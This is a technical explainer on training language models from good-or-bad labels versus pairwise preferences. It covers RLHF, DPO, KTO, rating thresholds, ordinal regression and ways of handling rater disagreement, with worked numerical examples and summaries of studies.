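# Post-training generative models from good-or-bad labels instead of pairwise preferences

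## How human judgments are used to train generative models

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material. It defines a probability distribution over outputs. For each prompt x, a language model gives every possible answer y a probability π(y|x). An answer is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The software draws one answer from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Training moves probability from some outputs to others.

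Most of a language model's training happens in pretraining, when developers fit the model to a vast collection of text by having it repeatedly predict the next token. A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and stray web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, answered in two sentences and stopped.

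This further training, called post-training, adjusts a pretrained model's behaviour using demonstrations, human judgments or automatic checks. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect demonstrations (prompts with good answers) and train the model to reproduce the answers, still by next-token prediction. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that good demonstrations are expensive and that qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct answer. People also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So after supervised fine-tuning, developers have the model produce its own answers and ask people to judge them.

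### Comparing outputs and judging them singly

Suppose a model gives four answers to the question of how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk.

| Answer | Comparisons won | Label when judged singly |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." | 3 of 3 | good |
| B. "About six minutes." | 2 of 3 | good |
| C. "Until it is done." | 1 of 3 | bad |
| D. "Twenty minutes." | 0 of 3 | bad |

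A rater can compare the answers two at a time and say which is better. Each of these verdicts is a pairwise preference. Four answers make six pairs, and a consistent rater who judges all six ends with the full order A, B, C, D. Alternatively, the rater can judge each answer by itself as good or bad. That takes four verdicts, each a good-or-bad label coded 1 for good and 0 for bad.

The labels settle four of the six comparisons, since each good answer beats each bad one, but they don't show how A compares with B or C with D. The six comparisons give the full order but don't show whether any answer is good. If the model had suggested twenty minutes, thirty, forty and an hour, the rater could still have ranked the four answers, and the record would have looked the same. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) met this problem in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence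 Reinforcement Learning* when they had people compare machine translations, because a tie did not show whether both translations were good or both were poor.

A comparison also leaves out how much better the winner is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm relying on comparisons alone can systematically recover the model people would most prefer. Such an algorithm cannot determine, for example, whether correcting a factual error on one prompt is worth more than improving the style on another. They propose using ratings of quality. A good-or-bad label is the coarsest possible rating, since it records an improvement only when an answer goes from bad to good.

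The word "binary" has two meanings in this literature. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), "binary preferences" are choices between two outputs, and Whitfill and Slocum use the word in the same way. But *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) uses "binary feedback" for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single output, which is a good-or-bad label. The term "binary cross-entropy" is compatible with both meanings, because it names a standard loss for any yes-or-no target, whether the target records that A beat B or that A is good. Graded comparisons can also be reduced to binary data. Lambert recounts that in some early projects raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, and the developers then kept only which answer had won. Readers can tell which meaning applies by checking whether each judgment in the data covers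 two outputs or one.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way of learning from pairwise preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. After supervised fine-tuning, developers train a reward model, a network that scores outputs as the raters would, and then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores.

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that gives a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and an answer. Raters never supply such numbers, so developers need a link between scores and choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have had since 1952:

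P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the four egg answers have scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, then A beats B with probability σ(1), about 0.73, and beats D with probability σ(4), about 0.98. The worse answer sometimes wins, most often when the two are similar in quality.

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. For one comparison that A won, the loss is

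−log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The loss is 0.31 if A's score is one point above B's and 1.31 if it is one point below. Gradient descent on the average loss raises the winners' scores and lowers the losers'.

These formulas depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no probability. As Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, and the zero point may differ between prompts. This is harmless for RLHF itself, since such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. It is a problem for anyone who wants to tell from the score whether an answer is good enough.

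In the last stage the model in training goes by the name of policy, written π, and a frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference model, π₀. The objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the expectation runs over prompts from a dataset and answers that the policy itself generates. The KL divergence is the average, over those same answers, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the reference model would seldom give. The weight β sets the price of straying.

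*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of RLHF to pretrained language models, gives several reasons for penalizing a policy as it moves away from its starting point. The reward model is reliable only on text resembling what the raters saw, and a policy that moves too far produces text unlike it. The penalty also preserves some variety in the outputs. In the paper's style experiments, the raters judged style alone, so only the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. According to Lambert, many developers now turn the penalty off when training on problems with automatically checkable answers.

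The datasets can be small. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 judgments for their style experiments, and in each one a person chose the best of four continuations. People preferred the resulting model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became the standard for RLHF, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

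### REINFORCE and the baseline

The objective contains an average over sampled text, and nobody can differentiate through the act of drawing a random token. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992, gets around this by estimating the gradient from samples:

∇J = E[(R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

Here J is the expected reward, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction to move the model's parameters to make answer y more likely. In RLHF, R is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for that answer, β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Without b, the software samples an answer, scores it, and makes it more likely in proportion to the score, or less likely if the score is negative.

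The number b is the baseline, and R − b is the advantage. Subtracting b does not change the gradient on average. Its average contribution is b times the sum, over all answers, of π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x). Each term of that sum equals ∇π(y|x), so the sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this proof. It holds for a baseline that varies from prompt to prompt, as long as b does not depend on the sampled answer.

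The baseline does change the noise. Suppose all the scores lie between 8 and 10. Without a baseline, training strongly raises the probability of every sampled answer, even poor ones, and the difference between poor and excellent answers emerges only over many samples. With b = 9, training immediately lowers the probability of poor answers and raises that of excellent ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the adjusted reward as a measure of how the outcome compares with what was expected.

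Most of the early large RLHF projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a later method related to REINFORCE that limits how much a single update can change the policy. With both methods, developers must keep generating new text from the model throughout training, which is slow.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both the sampling and the separate reward model. They start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

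π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. A one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds between two answers by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 7.4 when β = 0.5. The divisor Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is of little direct use because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many to compute.

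It can, however, be solved for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula involves only the difference between their rewards, and in that difference the intractable term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO, for a comparison that A won:

−log σ(β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)])

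This is the reward model's loss from before, with the reward model's score replaced by the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Researchers call that log-ratio the implicit reward. The language model serves as its own reward model, so fitting it to the raters' choices also trains the policy. Developers need only a fixed file of comparisons and ordinary gradient descent. Each update makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and the update is larger when the loser has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

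The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can lower the probability of both, provided the rejected answer's falls further. Lambert notes that the lost probability may go to outputs that are not in the data.

The derivation also depends on having two answers to one prompt. With only one labeled answer, there is no second reward to subtract, so log Z(x) stays in the equation. Losses designed for single labels therefore compare the implicit reward with a reference point instead of a second answer's reward. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* names Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) and binary classifier optimization (BCO) as the representative methods.

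### How single labels came back

Judging outputs one at a time is older than RLHF for language models. In TAMER, a system from 2009, people scored a program's actions as it performed them, and the program learned from a model of those scores. In the influential 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, people instead chose between clips of Atari play.

An early test on language was in machine translation. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used about 148,000 five-star ratings that eBay users had given to some 70,000 translated product titles. The ratings were too unreliable to bring a significant improvement, but implicit feedback from how people used the site's cross-language search did help.

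That left open whether the problem was single ratings themselves or how eBay had collected them. In the other translation study, Kreutzer and colleagues had 16 people rate 800 translations on a five-point scale and 14 people compare the same translations in pairs. Raters agreed with one another about equally in both tasks. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons. Correcting for harsh and lenient raters raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28. A reward model fitted to the corrected ratings tracked translation quality better than one fitted to the comparisons, and training with it improved the translations by more than one point of BLEU, an automatic score of similarity to human translations. The study was small and its raters were university students, but it is evidence against the common assumption that people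 are better at comparing than rating.

Ziegler and colleagues made the opposite choice a year later and collected comparisons. In early trials, people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and in synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Their objection was to fine-grained scores, so it applies less to labels with only two values. Pairwise comparisons still became the norm, first with InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022 and then with DPO in 2023.

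*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) revived training on single labels. It split each pair in existing comparison data into two examples, labeling the winner good and the loser bad. Models of 1 to 30 billion parameters trained on these labels matched or outperformed those trained with DPO on the intact pairs. This is surprising because the split is crude, as its inventors admit. In the egg example, if a rater preferred A to B, the split would label B bad even though it is a serviceable answer.

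Good-or-bad labels appeal to practitioners mostly for practical reasons. Ethayarajh and colleagues call them "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect" than preferences. Lambert describes a contract for comparison data worth about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, as a smaller one, and expects buyers to discard much of the early batches. Comparisons also require a second answer, which most products have no reason to show. Users of a translation service see one translation and, as Kreutzer and colleagues observe, cannot be expected to rate alternatives. They may well press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, though, and such buttons are among the most common ways to collect feedback on models in use. A company with these buttons collects labels at almost no cost, although eBay collected star ratings just as cheaply.

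## Turning quality scores into good-or-bad labels

A person who presses a thumbs-up button judges an answer by a private standard, but the data contains only the resulting label. Developers who start from scores, such as ratings from 1 to 10, also reduce them to good-or-bad labels when they choose a pass mark. The same statistical model can describe both cases.

### Quality, threshold and noise

The model assumes that every output has a quality q, a number that nobody observes directly, and that the rater has a threshold t on the same scale. A perfectly steady rater would call an output good whenever q reached t. Real raters get tired, misread things and change their minds, so the model adds a random error ε, and the rater says "good" when q + ε ≥ t. If the errors follow the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, then

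P(good) = σ(q − t)

P(good) is the probability of a good label, and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. An output exactly at the threshold gets a good label half the time, and the probability rises towards 1 as q climbs above t. The formula fixes the amount of noise. Dividing q − t by a number s adjusts it, with a small s for steady raters and a large s for erratic ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents this model as the two-class case of ordinal regression, a family of methods for ordered categories.

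The Bradley-Terry formula, σ(r(A) − r(B)), uses the reward of a rival answer, r(B), in place of the threshold t. A good-or-bad label is therefore like a comparison with an imaginary opponent of fixed quality. With pairwise comparisons, the zero point of the reward can differ from prompt to prompt. If raters apply the same threshold to every prompt, their labels put all answers on one scale, where t separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

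### What a threshold discards and what it adds

Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 10 and a developer counts 7 or more as good. The last column of the table shows the chance that a rater asked directly for a label would say "good", using the formula with t = 7 and treating each score as the answer's true quality.

| Prompt | Score | Label from the score | P(good) if asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
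| Easy | 10 | good | 0.95 |
| Easy | 7 | good | 0.50 |
| Easy | 6 | bad | 0.27 |
| Hard | 5 | bad | 0.12 |
| Hard | 3 | bad | 0.02 |
| Hard | 1 | bad | 0.002 |

If scores of 7 and above count as good, answers scoring 7 and 10 get the same label, while answers scoring 6 and 7 get opposite labels. Training on these labels doesn't reward a model for improving an answer from 7 to 10. Asking people directly for good-or-bad labels loses less information if several people judge each answer, because more of them will label the 10 good than the 7.

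Even so, labels measure quality most precisely near the threshold. The information that one label carries about q is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a good label. This is 0.25 at the threshold and 0.045 three points above it, so estimating the quality of the 10 as precisely as that of the 7 takes between five and six times as many labels. Pairwise comparisons don't have this problem, since comparing a 9 with a 10 is as informative as comparing a 6 with a 7.

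On the hard prompt all three answers are bad, so the labels don't distinguish the 5 from the 1. Pairwise comparisons would rank the answers and move the model towards the 5, but they would also record the 5 as a winner, just like the 10 on the easy prompt. A developer who wants the software to withhold an answer when none is acceptable needs to know that the 10 is acceptable and the 5 is not.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that pairwise comparisons could put Chinese paintings in order, but that some absolute ratings were needed to fix the scale of the scores. Experts rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The study then used two statistical methods to turn the comparisons into scores. The two methods' scores differed by 0.157 points on average when both were anchored to a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed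 on, and by 0.282 without those anchors.

### Choosing the threshold

The simplest choice is one threshold for all prompts. This gives "good" a constant meaning and works best when the task has a natural boundary, such as whether a step in a proof is correct. On open-ended tasks, the midpoint of the scale can be a poor threshold. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that about 80% of answers from a fairly weak model scored above 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. A threshold of 5 would have labeled all of those answers good. Labels carry the most information, one bit each, when half are good. They carry 0.72 bits when 80% are good and 0.29 bits when 5% are good.

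A separate threshold for each prompt, such as the average score of its answers, ensures that both labels occur wherever the scores differ. In the table, the averages are 7.7 for the easy prompt and 3 for the hard one, so the easy prompt's 7 would be labeled bad and the hard prompt's 5 good. The labels would then be relative to other answers to the same prompt, as pairwise preferences are. Labels from prompt-specific thresholds keep an absolute meaning only if someone sets each threshold by what a user would accept on that prompt.

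Setting a separate threshold for each rater addresses the problem that some raters give higher scores than others. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the outputs of eight systems on the same 290 items, and their average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. With a single threshold, the share of outputs labeled good would vary widely between the three raters. In the painting study, the average scores of the 15 experts ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, even though they could consult reference paintings for each score while rating. Some of that spread may come from the paintings, since each expert rated only one of three genres.

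The remedy is to give each rater j a separate threshold t_j. When developers have scores, they can subtract each rater's average and divide by that rater's standard deviation, as Kreutzer and colleagues did with their translation ratings, and then apply a common cutoff. When they have only labels, they must infer t_j from how often the rater says "good". Both methods assume that the raters saw outputs of similar quality. If one rater happened to receive the worst outputs, the correction would erase a real difference in quality. The correction also can't help when raters disagree about which outputs are better. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, the correlations between the three raters were only 0.17 to 0.18, and differences in harshness don't affect correlation.

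The last option is to drop the middle scores, for instance by labeling 9 and 10 good and 5 or less bad and discarding the rest. This removes the least reliable labels, which are those near the threshold. In the model, an output gets the wrong label 27% of the time if it is one point from the threshold and 12% of the time if it is two points away. Some developers similarly drop slight preferences from comparisons. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They favored the same answer again in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With just 29 slight preferences, the difference could be chance. The researchers then tested models only on the strong preferences. The drawback of discarding the middle is that a reward model trained on the remainder never sees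 a borderline case.

Any fixed threshold loses its usefulness as the model improves and nearly everything passes. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) instead changes the grades as a simulated robot learns. Early in training, the system makes fine distinctions among poor movements. Later, it groups all of them under a single low grade and adds new grades at the top.

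### What happens when the threshold moves

*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the threshold directly. In one of its tasks, a language model has to work out a simulated user's taste in films, represented by a hidden list of numbers. The model asks the user to choose between pairs of films and then estimates the list. Software, rather than a human rater, computes the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true list, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The reward is 1 if the similarity exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

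The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO at four thresholds. They also tried their own addition to PPO, which cuts an attempt short when the model stops making progress.

| Threshold | Success with plain PPO (%) | Success with early stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55.33 | 63.00 |
| 0.88 | 42.00 | 49.00 |
| 0.90 | 33.67 | 37.67 |
| 0.95 | 4.33 | 3.67 |

Zou and colleagues think training collapsed at a threshold of 0.95 because PPO seldom encountered a success to reinforce. At thresholds below 0.80, they add, nearly every attempt earns the reward, so it no longer separates better estimates from worse ones. They used 0.88 in their main experiments.

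However, the table exaggerates the damage, because the researchers appear to have measured success with the same threshold they used for training. A stricter threshold lowers the success rate even if the model is equally good. Scoring all four models at one common threshold would separate the two effects. The early-stopping results still give some support to the explanation. Early stopping gained 4 to 8 points at the three lower thresholds and nothing at 0.95, as one would expect if almost no signal was left to improve.

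### Whether ratings agree with comparisons

The best-known test suggested that people's ratings and comparisons don't reflect the same underlying quality, and that the choice of format therefore affects more than how much information survives. For this 2023 test, Bansal and colleagues took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. Thirteen crowd workers scored the 1,000 answers one at a time, and thirteen others chose the better answer in each pair or declared a tie. Four workers judged each item, and the analysis combined the verdicts of three. When the researchers used the ratings to rank the two answers in each pair, the ranking matched the result of the direct comparison for only 40.6% of the pairs.

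| Result | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the mismatch comes from ties. Where both formats produced a winner, they agreed about 66% of the time. Different people also disagree within a single format. Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table the same way gives 63%. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the table compares the verdicts of two groups, which should be steadier than one worker's. Still, much of the apparent conflict between the formats may be ordinary disagreement between people.

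Two further results from the same study suggest that the format itself has some effect. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats, and its verdicts matched on only 42% of them. Ties again accounted for most of the mismatches, and only 9% of the pairs had opposite winners. The researchers also collected ratings made with both answers in a pair shown side by side. These disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of pairs, even though both used the same 1 to 7 scale, so seeing the alternative seems to change what people look for.

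The 2018 translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, sometimes cited alongside this one, measured how reliable each format is, not whether the two formats agree. It compared raters with one another and also had them judge some items twice. The raters were more consistent with themselves in comparisons (α = 0.51) than in ratings (0.40), though the difference was not statistically significant. They also said comparing was slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 against 4.8 for rating on a scale where 10 meant very easy. Removing inconsistent raters improved agreement more for ratings than for comparisons. The eight most consistent of the 16 people who gave ratings reached an agreement of 0.51 with one another, while the five most consistent of the 14 who made comparisons reached 0.39.

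The painting study is better controlled because the same experts worked in both formats. Five experts per genre rated 50 paintings each on five aspects, rested for two days and then compared 612 pairs. Their agreement on the order of the paintings, measured by Kendall's W (1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. Each ranking from comparisons drew on many more judgments, but Zhao and colleagues found that the experts still agreed more with comparisons when the numbers were equalized. When the ratings were converted into wins and ties on the same 612 pairs, all five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs, against 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly. Familiarity with the paintings may explain some of the difference, as the comparisons always came second. The comparisons also took about 108 hours of expert time, against 7 for the ratings, mainly because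 there were twelve times as many of them.

People do not always make the same choice when they repeat a comparison, either. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* favored the same answer again in 68% of their 75 repeated comparisons, close to the 66% agreement between formats among the decisive pairs of 2023. The painting experts repeated 78% to 93% of their choices within the same round of work. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified people struggle to keep their preferences consistent when the answers are complex and high-quality.

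The problem for good-or-bad labels is concentrated near the threshold. Bansal and colleagues found that the pairs on which the formats conflicted were closer in rating than those on which they agreed. Two outputs far from the threshold on opposite sides will probably come out in the same order under either format. Outputs rated 6 and 7 may not, yet a threshold between them labels one bad and the other good, with no indication that the order is uncertain.

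### Keeping several grades

Developers who have scores need not reduce them to two values. Ordinal regression handles any number of grades by adding thresholds. With K grades there are K − 1 thresholds, t₁ < t₂ < … , and

P(grade k or lower) = σ(t_k − q)

The probability of exactly grade k is the probability of grade k or lower minus the probability of grade k − 1 or lower. Take three grades (bad, fair and good), thresholds of 4 and 7, and an output of quality 6. The probability of "bad" is σ(4 − 6), or 0.12. The probability of "fair" or lower is σ(7 − 6), or 0.73, so the probability of "fair" is 0.61 and the probability of "good" is 0.27. With two grades, the formula reduces to the one for good-or-bad labels.

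Two losses are common for training with this model. The first is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed grade. The second, the all-threshold loss, treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the losses. A "fair" then counts as a pass at the threshold of 4 and a fail at the threshold of 7, so one graded label is used as two good-or-bad labels. With either loss, training can learn the thresholds along with the scores, so nobody has to choose them.

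Afsharrad and colleagues tested these losses in 2026 on graded comparisons, in which people rated how much better one answer was than another on a seven-step scale. The thresholds therefore divide the difference between two rewards, so the results are only indirect evidence about grades for single outputs. They trained reward models from three language models on two datasets and evaluated them on two benchmarks. Their best version, which used the first loss, had a modest advantage overall. It outscored all three earlier ways of using graded comparisons in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Its clearest success was an average of 0.843 on the benchmark RewardBench, where the best earlier method scored 0.802. In other combinations it fell behind, once by 0.039.

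Learned thresholds were more clearly useful for predicting the grades. On 448 held-out comparisons, the reward model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. Fitting thresholds to reward models that were already trained gave at best 16.1% and 48.7%. The method also worked when every label was shifted by one step, with RewardBench scores between 0.808 and 0.846, because the thresholds moved to absorb the shift. This suggests it can handle raters who are uniformly harsh or lenient, but raters who differ from one another would still need separate thresholds.

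Kharyal and colleagues use grades for single outputs, in their case clips of simulated robots. Their method, R4, uses no thresholds. It draws one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted reward and penalizes the squared difference between rank and grade. An older method, rating-based reinforcement learning, pushes the predicted rewards of all clips with the same grade towards one value, whereas R4 lets them differ. In a study where eight people each gave 100 grades per task, robots trained with R4 learned faster and performed better than those trained with the older method. In simulations, R4 also matched or beat three comparison-based methods when it had as many grades as they had comparisons.

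The participants chose how many grades to use, from 4 to 12, and some grades contained only one clip. R4 worked despite this, but it uses only the order of the grades. With two grades, it draws one good and one bad clip and trains the reward model to rank the good one higher. This is a pairwise loss and leaves the level of the reward undetermined.

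## Treating disagreement between raters as uncertainty

The formula P(good) = σ(q − t) predicts that raters will disagree about any output whose quality q is near the threshold t. If 60% of raters call an answer good, the formula puts its quality 0.4 points above the threshold. But two other situations would produce the same 60%. The answer may be plainly good while 80% of the raters choose labels at random, so that the attentive 20% and half of the others say "good". Or 60% of people may want this kind of answer and 40% may not, with everyone certain of their own judgment.

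### Three reasons for a split vote

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or mistakes by the people running the study, and recommends fixing the cause. It calls disagreement "signal" when it arises because raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and recommends recording it. Disagreement over borderline outputs doesn't fit neatly into either category. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) treats ambiguity in the data as a separate source of disagreement, alongside task design and differences between annotators. It also separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic part.

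Raters often want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two comparison datasets. The raters had disagreed over the layout of an answer, personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request.

More votes help most against careless mistakes. If five raters each make a mistake 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right 94% of the time. Unclear guidelines can break that independence by leading everyone to the same mistake. For a borderline output, more votes help estimate the split more precisely, but raters will still disagree. When groups of raters want different things, more votes help estimate the size of each group, but not decide which group the model should satisfy.

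A vote count can't distinguish these causes, but asking the same people again helps. If a rater's errors are independent each time, a rater who twice judges a borderline answer with a 60–40 vote will give the same label both times with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. Raters who have opposed wishes, or who differ only in harshness, will repeat their labels almost every time. Careless raters can be identified by their mistakes on outputs whose label is obvious.

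### Summarizing the votes

Let p be the vote fraction that an output would get if everyone in the population judged it. A Bayesian estimate of p starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what is plausible before any votes arrive. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. With the uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely, k good votes out of n give

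mean = (k + 1)/(n + 2), variance = mean · (1 − mean)/(n + 3)

The table compares this estimate with three simpler summaries.

| Good votes | Majority label | Vote fraction | Unanimity filter | Bayesian mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | good | 1.00 | keep | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 3 of 5 | good | 0.60 | drop | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 5 of 5 | good | 1.00 | keep | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| 30 of 50 | good | 0.60 | drop | 0.60 | 0.07 |

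The majority label is the same in every row, although the strength of the evidence differs greatly. Under the uniform prior, the chance that most of the population would call the output good is 66% after 3 good votes of 5 and 98% after 5 of 5. The vote fraction differs between those two cases, but it is the same for 1 good vote of 1 as for 5 of 5.

The Bayesian mean can rank outputs differently from the vote fraction only when they have different numbers of votes, as can happen with thumbs-up buttons. If every output has five votes, the Bayesian mean is 1/7 + 5/7 × the vote fraction, so the order stays the same. An output with 1 good vote out of 1 has a higher vote fraction than one with 9 out of 10, but a lower Bayesian mean (0.67 versus 0.83).

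Unanimity filtering keeps only the outputs on which all raters agree. A panel of five would keep 59% of outputs with p = 0.9 and 9% of those with p = 0.6. The filter gets stricter as the panel grows, and 20 raters would agree on 12% of the outputs with p = 0.9. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, leaves out samples with high disagreement. If people disagree mainly about taste, layout and refusals, as the examples in *Diverging Preferences* suggest, such a filter removes many real differences of opinion along with the errors.

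Trimming the scores is a milder version. Raters for *Z-Reward* (2026), a reward model for generated images, score each image on its own, and the developers drop the highest and lowest scores before computing the distribution. With five good-or-bad labels, the same rule would turn 3 of 5 good into 2 of 3, and 4 of 5 into 3 of 3. It would therefore remove a lone dissenting label even if the rater had been careful.

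### Training on one vote at a time

Developers don't need several votes per output to train on the vote fraction. Suppose that one randomly chosen rater labels each answer the policy generates, and that this label L is the reward. The REINFORCE gradient is

E[(L − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

For a given answer y, only L is random, and its average is p(y), the answer's vote fraction in the population. The expected gradient is therefore

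E[(p(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

which is what training on the exact vote fraction would give. The argument works because the reward enters the gradient linearly. Single labels only add noise. When p is 0.6, one label has a variance of 0.24 and the average of five has a variance of 0.048.

The same holds for any loss of the form L · A + (1 − L) · B, where A is the loss for a good label and B the loss for a bad one. Cross-entropy has this form, and its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals p. Other losses can have their minimum elsewhere, and KTO tends to follow the majority label when labels conflict.

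Taking the majority first breaks the linearity and changes the training objective. Suppose 60% of people approve of model A's answers on each of two prompts, while model B's answers have 95% approval on one prompt and 40% on the other. Average approval is 60% for A and 67.5% for B. If the reward is the majority label of five raters, A's answers would count as good 68% of the time. B's would count as good almost always on the first prompt and 32% of the time on the second, or 66% on average. Training on majority labels would therefore favor A, even though B has higher average approval. As the panel grows, the majority label approaches a step function at p = 0.5, and the gain in reward from raising approval from 60% to 95% shrinks to zero.

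### Many votes on few outputs, or one vote on many

Linearity also bears on how to spend a budget of N votes. Suppose each of N/k outputs gets k votes. An average over these data, such as a gradient, has the variance

(kV + W)/N

where V is the variance of p between outputs and W is the average variance of a single vote, p(1 − p). More votes per output raise the first term and leave the second unchanged, so one vote per output is best. With 1,000 votes, V = 0.05 and W = 0.20, the variance is 0.00025 with one vote per output and 0.00045 with five. This assumes that new outputs cost nothing to produce. Developers still need repeated votes if they want to filter by agreement or know how certain the label of a particular output is.

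Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, tested the trade-off on pairwise data. They trained language models to predict the share of people who would prefer the second of two answers. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning on the vote fractions for 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and another by reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The reward was 1 − (s − L)², where s is the predicted share and L is the vote. The expected reward is highest when s equals the true share, so single votes suffice in principle.

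Single votes gave better predictions than ten votes, with a mean squared error of 0.076 against 0.097 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.089 against 0.114 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Li and colleagues attribute this to the tenfold variety of prompts, but the two versions also differed in training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the votes. With a logarithmic reward, however, the single-vote version of Qwen had an error of 0.119, slightly worse than the ten-vote version. The votes came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, so the experiment gives little evidence of how careless or tired human raters would change the results.

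### When uncertainty changes the best policy

When the objective is linear in p, the probability of a good label, only the mean of p matters. If the reward is the estimate of p, two outputs with an estimate of 0.6 get the same reward, even if one estimate comes from five votes and the other from five hundred. Developers have to add a nonlinear step for the uncertainty to change which policy is best.

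One such step is to penalize uncertainty by setting the reward to the mean minus c standard deviations. With c = 1, an output whose only vote was good gets a reward of 0.67 − 0.24 = 0.43, while an output with 30 good votes out of 50 gets 0.53. Without the penalty, the first output would get the higher reward. The reason for this caution is that reinforcement learning favors outputs with high rewards, including rewards that are high by mistake.

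The penalty should use the uncertainty of the estimate, which shrinks as more people vote. The standard deviation of the votes, √(p(1 − p)), stays at about 0.49 for an output with 60% approval, however many people vote. Penalizing it would steer the model away from outputs that people disagree about.

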